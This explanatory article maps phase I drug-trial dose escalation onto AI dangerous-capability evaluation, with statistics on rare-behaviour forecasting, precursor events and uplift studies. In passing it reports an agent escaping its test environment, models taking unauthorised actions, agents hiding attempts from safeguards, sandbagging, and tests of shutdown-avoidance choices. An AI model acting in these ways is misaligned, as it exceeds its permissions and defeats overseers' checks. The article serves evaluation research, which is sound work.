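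The steps shrink because the same percentage increase usually adds more risk near the dangerous level. Suppose the odds of harm rise with the square of the dose, so each doubling multiplies them by four. Doubling a dose that harms 1% of patients then raises the rate of harm to about 4%. Doubling a dose that harms 25% raises the rate to about 57%, whereas increasing that dose by a third raises the rate to only about 37%.

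Small steps take more time and more patients. Covering a hundredfold range takes 7 doublings but 14 steps of the modified Fibonacci sequence. With three patients at each new level, doubling takes 21 patients and the Fibonacci sequence takes 42, and the extra patients mostly receive doses too weak to treat their cancer. A very low start also adds steps, about ten doublings if it is 1,040 times lower. Some designs therefore double the dose until the first side effects appear and then take smaller steps.

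This compromise relies on milder effects appearing before severe ones. In AI, even a doubling can be too large a step, as it was for Grok 4 Fast when padding increased from 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. The Royal Statistical Society asks researchers to justify the dose steps in every first-in-human protocol and to estimate beforehand how many adverse reactions each dose will cause. An AI evaluator could do both without adopting any particular statistical design.

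When each stage adds more users, the rule of three shows how much a step can risk. If none of n users causes harm, a next stage with k times as many similar users could still produce up to about 3 × k harm events on average. After 1,000 users without harm, moving to 2,000 could produce about six harm events, and moving to 10,000 about 30. A developer who needs to rule out even one harm event needs better evidence than the absence of harm in the previous stage.

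### What could replace animal studies in AI

AI developers have three main substitutes for preclinical evidence: smaller models, harmless proxy tasks and trends from earlier models.

Smaller models are cheaper to test and usually less dangerous, which is why OpenAI used smaller reinforcement learning runs in August 2026. But a small model may be unable to attempt a dangerous task, just as the monkeys lacked the receptor on the cells that mattered, and then its failure is no evidence about a larger model. Small models can also make the danger look greater than it is, since they are generally easier to jailbreak.

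A harmless proxy task, such as breaking into a sealed practice network, requires the same skills as a dangerous task without the same consequences. The Royal Statistical Society's distinction applies here because evaluators can repeat a proxy task until they know a model's success rate almost exactly, and still have little idea how that rate relates to the model's success against real, defended networks.

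Extrapolating from earlier models means assuming that the next model will follow the same trend. Newer models usually gain more from large token budgets, so a forecast based on older models or small budgets would probably be too low.

Eliciting a current model's abilities with the best tools may also indicate what its successor could do without them. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better prompts, tools and similar techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would have. The institute, part of the British government, considers this approach promising but has not presented it as a proven forecasting method.

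### Forecasting rare behaviours from small samples

The most developed of these forecasts is for a larger number of queries to the same model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked whether a few hundred queries could predict the worst results from tens of thousands.

Their method relies on an evaluator being able to put the same query to a model many times, whereas a patient given a dose either has a dose-limiting toxicity or does not. The share of harmful answers is the query's elicitation probability, p. A query whose first answer was harmless may have a p of 1 in 1,000, and other queries may have a much higher p.

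The researchers convert each p into a score, ψ, and look at how the highest scores grow as the sample gets larger. If ψₙ is the score that only one query in n exceeds, they assume a straight line between ψₙ and the logarithm of n:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

ln(1/n) = aψₙ + b

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

The method estimates a (which is negative) and b from the ten highest scores in the test sample, extends the line to a larger n, and converts the result back with pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)). It is justified by extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, which shows that the highest values in large samples follow this pattern for many distributions.

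Suppose that one query in 100 has a p above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a p above 1%. This tenfold increase in n reduces −ln p from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. Continuing the line gives a p of about 4.6% for the top query in 10,000 and 13% for the top query in 100,000. An evaluator who wanted no single query to succeed more than 5% of the time would stop at about 10,000 queries.

#### Tests and errors

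Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude models. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained not to refuse wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with results for much larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal curve to all the probabilities in the sample instead of only the highest.

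A second set of tests measured behaviour that nobody had tried to provoke. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, with system prompts (standing instructions) for ordinary jobs such as sales or medicine.

The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

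| Quantity forecast | Jones and colleagues' method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability that any query produces a specific harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability of a key harmful word, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output across all queries, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |

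The method clearly beats the baseline, but its average error is 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to predict the result for 90,000. The other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average to bring the average error to 1.7. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so these misses were small in absolute terms. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because an evaluator who sees a low forecast is more likely to escalate.

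Calculating the probability of one exact sentence takes little compute, but that probability is a poor measure of harm because a model can convey the same information in many ways. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The average error fell to 0.17, and in 75% of cases the researchers correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

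The method assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones, but real attackers adapt, and the researchers did not test that. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while a popular model may receive billions of queries. Each forecast uses just ten data points and comes without a margin of error. The method could still support an escalation rule for the number of queries, with new data correcting the forecast at each level, but it can't predict what a more capable model will do.

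### Testing at intervals of training computation

For models still in training, some developers adopted a simpler step based on effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase. Both companies also planned tests every three months to catch gains from further training and better tools.

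A fixed ratio limits how much computation a developer can add between tests, but not how much capability the model gains. If better elicitation is worth 5 to 20 times more training computation, it is worth about one to two fourfold steps, so a poorly elicited model could look as if it belonged one or two levels lower.

It is unclear whether any developer still tests at fixed intervals of computation. In December 2025, METR found that nine of twelve policies specified when or how often the company would evaluate its models, but it counted schedules of every kind. Typical times were during training and before and after deployment. Testing only before release would be too late for a model that becomes dangerous during training, the case OpenAI's Critical level is meant to cover.

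### Starting with the safeguards removed

Evaluators often test a new model with its safeguards reduced or removed, which looks like starting a drug trial at the highest dose. They do this because a refusal can hide an ability. The AI Security Institute warns that evaluators may badly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could do with a model if they do not test at the upper limit of its abilities. Safeguards can also fail after release if users jailbreak the model or, when its weights are public, cheaply retrain it.

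Testing a model before adding safeguards can give early warning. METR quotes OpenAI's finding that a version of its research agent, deep research, without safeguards was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats. If OpenAI had tested only the version with safeguards, it might have seen only refusals.

Removing the safeguards puts a test at the top of one scale, but the evaluator can keep the others low. A model that only answers questions from a few vetted experts, with no tools or internet access, can do little direct harm even if it never refuses. Such a test is a reasonable place to start because it is closer to exposing human cells to a drug in a dish than to giving a volunteer the highest dose.

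The comparison with testing a drug in a dish fails for agents because an agent can escape its test environment on its own, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. An evaluator can lower this risk by testing without tools first, then adding them one at a time and strengthening the containment before each addition. But the strength of containment needed depends on how well the model can hack, which the test is meant to measure.

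## Which events count as harm, and how many are tolerable

An escalation rule is based on counting events, so before the first run the evaluator has to write down which outcomes count against a level and how many are too many. Drug researchers can count the harm itself, but an AI evaluator worried about a catastrophe has to choose a precursor event that predicts it (premise 3).

### How trials define and grade toxicity

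Cancer researchers grade side effects from 1 to 5 on a shared scale, the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events. Grade 1 is mild, grade 3 severe, grade 4 life-threatening and grade 5 fatal. Each kind of event has its own criteria, so two doctors who read the same blood test should give it the same grade. Each trial's protocol states which events, at which grades and within which observation window, count as dose-limiting toxicities. A typical definition covers most events of grade 3 or higher in the first three or four weeks of treatment, with exceptions for those doctors can easily manage.

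A severe event counts against a dose only if it meets the protocol's definition of dose-limiting and occurs within the observation window. In the phase I trial of sotorasib, a lung cancer drug, 15 of 129 patients had a grade 3 or 4 side effect from the drug, according to *Sex-Related Safety Signals of Sotorasib in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*. *Targeted Therapies for Kirsten Rat Sarcoma (KRAS) G12C Mutant Metastatic Non-Small-Cell Lung Cancers* reports that none of the patients had a dose-limiting side effect.

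Oncologists can accept a target rate of dose-limiting toxicities of 20% to 33% partly because most of these toxicities are reversible. The sotorasib trial's only grade 4 event, a sharp rise in a liver enzyme, resolved after doctors reduced the dose and gave steroids. Healthy volunteers get no medical benefit from the drug to offset an injury, and trials in healthy people commonly stop after a single serious reaction.

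### Setting a limit for precursor events

A target rate is an amount of harm that investigators plan to cause. If 12 patients receive a dose with a 25% rate of dose-limiting toxicity, investigators should expect three events. No such rate is acceptable for a catastrophe. A much lower target does not solve the problem, because investigators would still have to observe some events to identify a rate of 1 in 1,000. The target therefore has to apply to precursor events.

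The limit for precursor events can come from the limit for the harm itself. In a talk about tests that he had developed with a team at Anthropic, Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, described collecting statistics on single interactions, simulating the hundreds of thousands that a year of deployment might involve, and working backwards to a threshold. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

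tolerable precursor rate = tolerable harm rate ÷ chance that a precursor event leads to harm

Suppose a developer will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe over a year with 200,000 interactions. That allows a catastrophe rate of 1 in 2 billion interactions, which nobody could measure. If one precursor event in a million would lead to catastrophe, the tolerable precursor rate is 1 in 2,000 interactions, which an evaluator can measure. However, some catastrophes may come without a precursor event. If only half of them follow one, the tolerable rate falls to 1 in 4,000.

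The one-in-a-million figure is the weak point. Measuring it directly would mean letting catastrophes happen, so it has to rest on an argument about what else would prevent the precursor event from leading to harm.

A useful precursor event meets four requirements:

- It comes before the harm, early enough for someone to stop.
- It is common enough near the limit for a cohort of affordable size to show it.
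- People can recover from it.
- Its relation to the harm stays the same as models become more capable.

The hardest requirement to check is that the relation between precursor events and catastrophes stays stable. If one precursor event in 10,000 leads to catastrophe with a more capable model, instead of one in a million, the tolerable rate of precursor events falls from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200,000. An evaluator who kept the old limit would accept 100 times the tolerable risk and could not detect the mistake from the event counts.

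### Blocked unauthorised actions

One event that could count as harm is an agent's attempt at an unauthorised action that a safeguard blocks. Such events can come early. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that models at OpenAI had taken milder unauthorised actions weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Blocked attempts are also easy to log, and the block prevents the damage.

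But the count depends on the safeguard as well as on the model. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and the safeguard blocks 90. A more capable agent hides its 100 attempts better, and the safeguard blocks only 50. The count of precursor events falls from 90 to 50, while the number of successful unauthorised actions rises from 10 to 50. Evaluators can correct for this by staging their own attempts to measure the share the safeguard catches, then dividing the count by that share. The correction works only if the staged attempts are as hard to catch as the model's.

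### Success on a proxy laboratory task

For biological weapons, the closest safe substitute is harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with language models completed the three core tasks, compared with five without.

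This precursor event was too rare. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without, but the actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%. At those rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers learned more from earlier, more common events. They divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the completion rate was higher in the language-model group. Their statistical model gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that access to language models helped people progress. Intermediate steps therefore meet the requirement that events be common, but they are further from the harm, and many people who reach them go no further.

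Results were very different when the proxy was written and computer-based biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, and on three of four tests they outscored experts who had no language models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such figures directly, because paper and laboratory studies measure different abilities. An escalation rule still has to use one or the other. Escalation might have stopped at this level under a rule based on the written problems, but would probably have continued under one based on completed laboratory work.

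The relation between laboratory success and harm also changes from one generation of models to the next. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the DNA assembly task from the trial by Hong and colleagues. In the original records, 56 people in the language-model group requested the right materials and only 12 (21%) succeeded, which made lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. The laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and 41% of those succeeded. Many of the others had received wrong advice from the models. The paper found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a limit based on the 2025 results would be out of date.

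Participants in this trial did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so even full success would leave those barriers untested. Researchers disagree about how much protection inexperience provides. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

### Measured uplift to novices

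*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift as the change in what people can do that results from access to AI. Uplift is a better guide to added risk than a model's raw score because it accounts for what people could do without AI.

An Amazon study shows the difference between expert-level instructions and material uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 people with limited technical training to plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack on paper. Some used an unreleased model and others used only ordinary internet search. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them. In every field, they rated the model's instructions as expert-level in at least 19% of cases, above the study's limit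 of 10%. But only the radiological plans met the study's criteria for material uplift. If strong models now exceed the limit in every field, the expert-level test no longer separates the more dangerous cases from the rest.

Gupta and colleagues fixed their criteria in advance, as in a trial protocol. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the measure's range, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used the model to revise an existing plan. Requiring both kinds of improvement reduces false alarms but makes it more likely that real uplift will be missed. In the chemical field, for example, the model improved the operational side of revised plans, but this did not count as material uplift. After the radiological result, Amazon changed the model's training and content filters and repeated the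 test, and the model no longer exceeded the limits.

Uplift is an imperfect precursor because it depends on who receives the help and because a ratio can hide the size of the change. A novice whose chance of success rises from 0.01% to 0.1% has a tenfold uplift but gains only 0.09 percentage points. A well-equipped team that goes from 40% to 60% has a 1.5-fold uplift but gains 20 points. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting results separately for each group of users and level of expertise.

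The baseline also changes over time. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search results to keep language models out of the comparison group. If developers compare each new model with the best tools already available, five releases in a row could each show a modest 1.5-fold uplift and together multiply people's ability by 7.6. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without language models, would reveal the accumulated change.

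### A 2026 proposal for uplift studies

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a standard design with three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The main result is the uplift ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it

If nobody succeeds without AI and someone succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. Testing the AI alone matters because novices often use it badly, so a study of novices can understate what a more skilled user would achieve. Zhang and colleagues found that language models working alone often beat novices who were using them.

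Under the proposal, researchers would choose the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, such as U = 5, and recruit enough people for a 95% chance of detecting it (95% power) at a 5% significance level. This makes missing a real effect as likely as a false alarm, whereas the 80% power used in many studies makes it four times as likely.

The size of a trial depends largely on the smallest uplift considered important. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, a one-sided test would need about 44 people in each group to detect a fivefold uplift and about 440 to detect a doubling. A fivefold threshold may also be too high. In the earlier studies that Vaccaro and colleagues list, the highest ratio is 2.5, for Claude Opus 4, and Zhang and colleagues note that this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put the model in a stricter safety category.

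When a study finds no significant uplift, the proposal requires an equivalence test before anyone treats the result as evidence of safety. The researchers set limits for an acceptable effect in advance, then run two one-sided tests to rule out effects below the lower limit and above the upper limit. The upper limit is the important one for safety. In the laboratory trial, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates was 0.24 to 2.62, which rules out a fivefold uplift but not a doubling. Reporting this is more informative than reporting no significant difference.

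Vaccaro and colleagues also want evidence that a harmless proxy predicts performance on other, similar tasks. They suggest that the proxy should explain more than 25% of the variation in new data. That could still leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained, which is a lot of uncertainty when deciding whether to escalate.

### Why the highest danger detected is an underestimate

Evaluators usually run many tests, from mild to severe, and judge a model by the most dangerous ability they find. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, analyse this practice mathematically. They place all tests on a single scale of danger, y. The sensitivity r(y) is the rate at which tests at that point on the scale detect an ability that the model really has. The estimate, ŷ, is the highest level of danger that any test detects. If the model's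 true level is Y, then for any lower level x:

P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to Y

The estimate can be as low as x only if every test between x and Y misses. If the sensitivity is k everywhere, the probability that they all miss is exp(−k(Y − x)).

The estimate cannot be too high, because the analysis assumes that tests for abilities above the model's true level never give a positive result. It is too low when tests miss abilities near the top of the model's range. If test sensitivity is constant, the average shortfall approaches 1/k as models become more dangerous.

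In one example, danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, rises by one unit per time step, and crosses the threshold at 5. The better set of tests is four times as sensitive as the weaker set, and the results match sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. On average, the better tests detect the crossing 0.5 steps late and the weaker ones 1.5 steps late. The weaker tests also have a just under 10% chance of never detecting it. If sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has built harder tests, the chance of never detecting the crossing rises to about 10% for the better set and 40% for the weaker one.

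The same formula gives a safety margin. If sensitivity is constant, the estimate has a 95% chance of falling no more than about 3/k below the true level. This margin is 1.5 units for the better tests and 6 for the weaker ones. Since the threshold is 5 units from the bottom of the scale, a model could fail all the weaker tests and still be above the threshold.

Bova and colleagues do not estimate the sensitivity of any real set of tests, and explain why doing so would be difficult. A single scale of danger also requires an ordering that real abilities may not have. If a model is sandbagging, the sensitivity of many tests could fall at once. Even so, an escalation rule that treats the highest danger detected as the true level will tend to underestimate the danger and go too far. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the testing budget between abilities just beyond those already found and much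 more severe ones. Testing only near the threshold would give developers little warning that models were approaching it.

### When the highest tolerable dose is the wrong aim

A trial can count the right events and still have the wrong goal. The search for a maximum tolerated dose is based on the assumption that more of a drug works better, which was reasonable for older chemotherapy. *Key Considerations for Improving Dosage Optimization in Oncology* (2025), from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), explains that many newer cancer drugs reach their maximum effect before their maximum toxicity. Raising the dose beyond the point of maximum effect adds side effects but no benefit.

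The FDA launched Project Optimus in 2021 to change how companies choose doses of cancer drugs. According to the FDA's *Project Optimus*, poorly chosen doses can add toxicity without making a drug more effective or cause side effects that force patients to stop taking a useful drug. The agency encourages companies to compare several doses in randomised trials as early as possible. It finalised its guidance in August 2024 (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA finalizes guidance on dose optimization studies for cancer drugs*).

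Sotorasib became a prominent test of the new approach. Its phase I trial tested daily doses from 180 to 960 mg, and patients responded at every dose. No patient had a dose-limiting toxicity, so there was no reason to stop below the top dose, and 960 mg became the approved dose. But the body absorbs only a limited amount of the drug, so 180 mg and 960 mg produced similar exposure, according to *Improving the Dosing Schedules of Targeted Anticancer Agents*. When the FDA gave the drug accelerated approval in 2021, it required its manufacturer, Amgen, to compare 960 mg with 240 mg.

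The comparison involved 209 patients. The response rates come from the same review, and the other results come from the trial abstract, *Sotorasib 960 mg versus 240 mg in pretreated KRAS G12C advanced NSCLC*.

| Result | 960 mg | 240 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose tumours responded | 32.7% | 24.8% |
| Median survival | 13.0 months | 11.7 months |
| Drug-related side effects of grade 3 or higher | 35.6% | 19.2% |
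| Patients who stopped the drug because of side effects | 12.5% | 9.6% |

The evidence that the higher dose causes more harm is stronger than the evidence that it is more effective. Severe side effects were 16.4 percentage points more common at the higher dose, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 4 to 28. The response rate was 7.9 points higher, but the interval runs from about −4 to 20, so the higher dose may be no more effective. The confidence intervals for survival also overlap heavily.

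Before the comparison of sotorasib doses had finished, The Cancer Letter's *Data presented at ESMO strengthens concern that the labeled dose of sotorasib is not optimal* (2022) urged the FDA to delay full approval until it had the results. Amgen argued in *LUMAKRAS® (sotorasib) Dose Comparison Study Results* that 960 mg offered the better balance of benefit and risk. The FDA accepted that the company had met the requirement, and 960 mg remained the standard dose (CancerNetwork, 2024). The case shows that the original trial could not establish whether 960 mg was the right dose, though it does not prove that the dose was wrong.

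Trials increasingly look for the optimal biological dose, the one with the best balance of benefit and harm. *TrialDesignBench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) says that this change has made many earlier trial designs obsolete. Finding that dose requires judging how much harm a benefit is worth. If only tumour response and severe side effects are considered, 240 mg of sotorasib is the better dose when avoiding one severe side effect is worth more than about half a tumour response (7.9 ÷ 16.4 = 0.48).

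### The best level of access to AI

A developer that gives users as much access as its safeguards can support is aiming for the AI equivalent of the maximum tolerated dose. A better aim would be the lowest level of access that provides nearly all the benefit, subject to a fixed limit on precursor events. For some uses, that level may be well below what the limit would allow. For example, very large token budgets barely improved performance on medical questions but kept improving it on hacking tasks, so a medical service could use a small budget with little loss in performance.

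The best level will differ between users. A security team may need a model with strong hacking abilities to find flaws before attackers do, but most people gain little from those abilities. CSIS recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model, and giving defenders secure access to advanced abilities.

Developers could compare two levels of access the way Amgen compared two doses, by randomly assigning similar users to each level and measuring the useful work completed and the rate of precursor events. Both levels would have to be below the safety limit, because the people at risk from misuse are mostly outsiders who have not consented to the experiment. A developer also cannot weigh benefit against harm as a doctor and patient can, because much of the benefit goes to its users and much of the risk to everyone else.

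Exposure in a test for dangerous capabilities treats no patients and produces no useful work, so the best level is the lowest one that can answer the evaluator's question.

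## The 3+3 rule and its weaknesses

Once investigators have defined a dose-limiting toxicity, they need a rule for deciding what to do next based on the number of toxicities at each dose. An up-and-down rule from the late 1940s tends to settle on a dose that harms about half the patients, which is too many for most cancer trials. *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials* (Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu, 2009) describes the 3+3 rule as the first rule-based design that doctors adopted widely. The rule is simple enough that a few lines of algebra show how well it works.

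### The rule step by step

The investigators fix the dose levels in advance and begin with one that they expect to be safe. At each level they take these steps:

1. Treat three patients and wait until the observation window ends.
2. If none of the three has a dose-limiting toxicity, go up a level.
3. If one of the three has one, treat three more patients at the same level. Go up if none of the new patients has one, and stop otherwise.
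4. If two or three of the first three have one, stop.

After stopping, the investigators return to the level below. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) describes a version in which six patients must have received that lower dose. It becomes the maximum tolerated dose if no more than one of the six has had a dose-limiting toxicity.

The stomach cancer trial described earlier already had six patients at the dose it recommended, so it needed no extra ones. An invented trial shows the other steps:

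| Dose level | Patients with a dose-limiting toxicity | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | Go up |
| 2 | 1 of 3 | Stay |
| 2 | 0 of 3 more, making 1 of 6 | Go up |
| 3 | 0 of 3 | Go up |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | Stay |
| 4 | 1 of 3 more, making 2 of 6 | Stop and return to level 3 |
| 3 | 1 of 3 more, making 1 of 6 | Recommend level 3 |

The trial uses 21 patients, four of whom have a dose-limiting toxicity. The investigators reject level 4 because of two events in six patients, a result compatible with a true rate between 4% and 78%. They will not test that level again, even if the second event was due to chance.

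### The chance of going up

Let p be the true rate of dose-limiting toxicity at a level, and suppose that patients react independently. The trial can go up from that level in two ways. All three of the first patients may stay free of toxicity, which has probability (1 − p)³. Or exactly one may have a toxicity, with probability 3p(1 − p)², and then all three of the next patients stay free of it, with probability (1 − p)³. Together:

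P(go up) = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)²(1 − p)³

- For p = 0.1, this is 0.729 + 0.177 = 0.906, or about 91%.
- For p = 0.3, it is 0.343 + 0.151 = 0.494, or about 49%.
- For p = 0.5, it is 0.125 + 0.047 = 0.172, or about 17%.

A dose that seriously harms three in ten patients therefore has about a one in two chance of passing. A dose that seriously harms half of patients still has about a one in six chance.

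Multiplying these chances across the levels gives the probability that a trial ends at each one. The table assumes five levels and the simplest version of the rule, in which the investigators recommend the level below the one where they stopped and don't treat more patients there first. If they pass the fifth level, they recommend it.

| True rate of dose-limiting toxicity | Chance of passing the level once there | Chance that the trial recommends it |
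|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 26% |
| 20% | 71% | 32% |
| 30% | 49% | 26% |
| 50% | 17% | 5% |

In the remaining 3% of trials, the investigators stop at the first level and recommend no dose. If they are looking for the dose with a 30% rate, they choose it about a quarter of the time and a lower dose about two-thirds of the time. An average trial treats about 15 patients, seven at the two lowest levels and fewer than three at the 30% level.

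### What three clean results prove

If none of three patients has a toxicity, the equation behind the rule of three gives the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate:

(1 − p)³ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 0.63

After three patients with no toxicities, the investigators can rule out only toxicity rates above 63% (at 95% confidence), which is two to three times the usual target of 20% to 33%. After six patients with no toxicities, the bound falls to 39%. One toxicity in six patients also allows the trial to move to a higher dose, and the bound is then 58%.

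If risk never falls as the dose rises, then after three clean cohorts at successive levels, all nine patients count as evidence about the lowest level, and the upper bound on risk there is 28%. But only three patients provide evidence about the highest level, from which the investigators are about to escalate.

### The main criticisms

The 3+3 rule has no stated target toxicity rate, so investigators who want 20% and investigators who want 33% would follow the same steps. According to Bartroff and Lai's *Approximate Dynamic Programming and Its Applications to the Design of Phase I Cancer Trials* (2010), the statistician Barry Storer wrote in 1989 that the rule seemed to aim for about 33%. Yet it accepts a dose only if at most one patient in six, or 17%, has a toxicity. The definition of "maximum tolerated dose" also varies. Le Tourneau and colleagues explain that American trials define it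 as the highest dose at which no more than 33% of patients have a dose-limiting toxicity, while European and Japanese trials define it as the lowest dose at which at least 33% do, and then recommend the dose below.

Without a target, the result depends on seemingly minor choices, such as the spacing of the levels and the exact form of the rule. A trial has a 71% chance of getting past a single level with a 20% toxicity rate, but only a 36% chance of getting past three closely spaced levels with rates near 20%. In a variant called "best of five", investigators add patients one at a time and move to the next dose after no toxicities in three patients, one in four or two in five. By the same kind of calculation, this variant passes a dose with a 30% rate 84% of the time and a dose with a 50% rate half the time.

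The rule also ignores results from earlier levels. Suppose one trial has had no toxicities in nine patients before the current level, while another has had three in 18. If one of the first three patients at the current level has a toxicity, the rule prescribes the same next step in both trials. The rule gives no guidance later, when investigators often give the chosen dose to a larger group. Paoletti, Ezzalfani and Le Tourneau (2015), in *Statistical controversies in clinical research*, point out that if two of the next eight patients have severe toxicities, investigators cannot use the rule to judge whether the dose is too high.

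Some of the waste comes from which adverse events trials count, and a better escalation rule alone would not change that. Paoletti and colleagues cite a database of 54 trials with about 25,000 adverse events possibly related to treatment. Only the 161 dose-limiting toxicities helped determine the maximum tolerated dose.

Another complaint is that many patients receive doses too low to help them. Every dose level takes at least three patients, even if it proves harmless. Le Tourneau and colleagues list 21 first-in-human trials that used the 3+3 rule for cancer drugs later approved in the United States. Twelve of those trials had six or more levels, and the temozolomide trial had 15.

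Records of actual trials support this complaint less clearly. Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues (2012), in *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs*, compared 84 trials of targeted drugs and found that similar numbers of patients were treated below the maximum tolerated dose under the 3+3 rule and under newer designs. The newer designs covered at least twice as wide a range of doses, which suggests greater efficiency, but investigators may have chosen those designs when they expected to need a wide range.

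The most serious criticism of the rule is that it often picks the wrong dose, as the five-level example shows. In simulations it does so more often than designs that use all the data. Burnett and colleagues call such rule-based designs "seriously flawed". Paoletti and colleagues add that for a quarter of the cancer drugs registered by the FDA, the dose on the label differs from the one found in phase I. This is weak evidence against the 3+3 rule in particular, since later trials can give good reasons to change a dose. Paoletti and colleagues argue that the main obstacles to finding the right dose are small samples and crude endpoints, whichever design investigators use.

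### The case for the rule

A doctor can apply the 3+3 rule from a single page, without software or a statistician, and anyone can check the decision afterwards. The only assumption about the drug is that toxicity rises with dose. Burnett and colleagues note that the design takes no time to prepare, but they consider it a serious problem that doctors can use it to avoid working with a statistician.

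The rule is also cautious. In the five-level example, about 18% of patients have a dose-limiting toxicity, below the usual target range. This protects the people in the trial, but the drug can then enter phase II at a dose too low to show that it works.

Newer designs can fail badly if investigators leave out basic precautions. *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (Oron and Hoff, 2018) describes a cancer trial, published in 2004, that chose each dose with a statistical model. It started at the third of six levels. When none of the first six patients had a dose-limiting toxicity, the investigators jumped to the sixth level, where three of four patients had one. They went down to the fourth level, where five of six had one, then to the third, where three of six did. In all, 11 of the 22 patients had a dose-limiting toxicity. Under the 3+3 rule, the investigators could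 not have skipped the fourth level, and they would almost certainly have stopped there. Most model-based trials now forbid skipping levels, so the case is a better argument for that precaution than for the 3+3 rule.

The 3+3 rule also limits the damage from one misjudged event early in a trial. Doctors sometimes mistake a symptom of the cancer for a side effect of the drug. Paoletti and colleagues say that the best-known model-based design is very sensitive to such early events, while the 3+3 rule is much more robust. They also grant that the rule has worked reasonably well for chemotherapy drugs with a narrow margin between the effective dose and the toxic one.

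### Three decades of dominance

The continual reassessment method, a model-based design published in 1990, re-estimates the risk at every dose as results come in. In 2007, Rogatko and colleagues found that only 20 of 1,235 cancer phase I trials published between 1991 and 2006 had used a design of this newer kind.

Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026) collect several later counts in *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, and the table adds these to Rogatko's. The counts cover different kinds of trial, so they give only a rough trend.

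| Cancer trials counted | 3+3 rule | Including variants or other fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Published 1991–2006 | not separated | 98% |
| Targeted drugs, 2000–2010 | 49% | 91% |
| Drug combinations, 2011–2013 | not separated | 88% |
| Published 2020–2022 | 74% | 81% |
| Protocols from 2021–2024 | 40% | not given |

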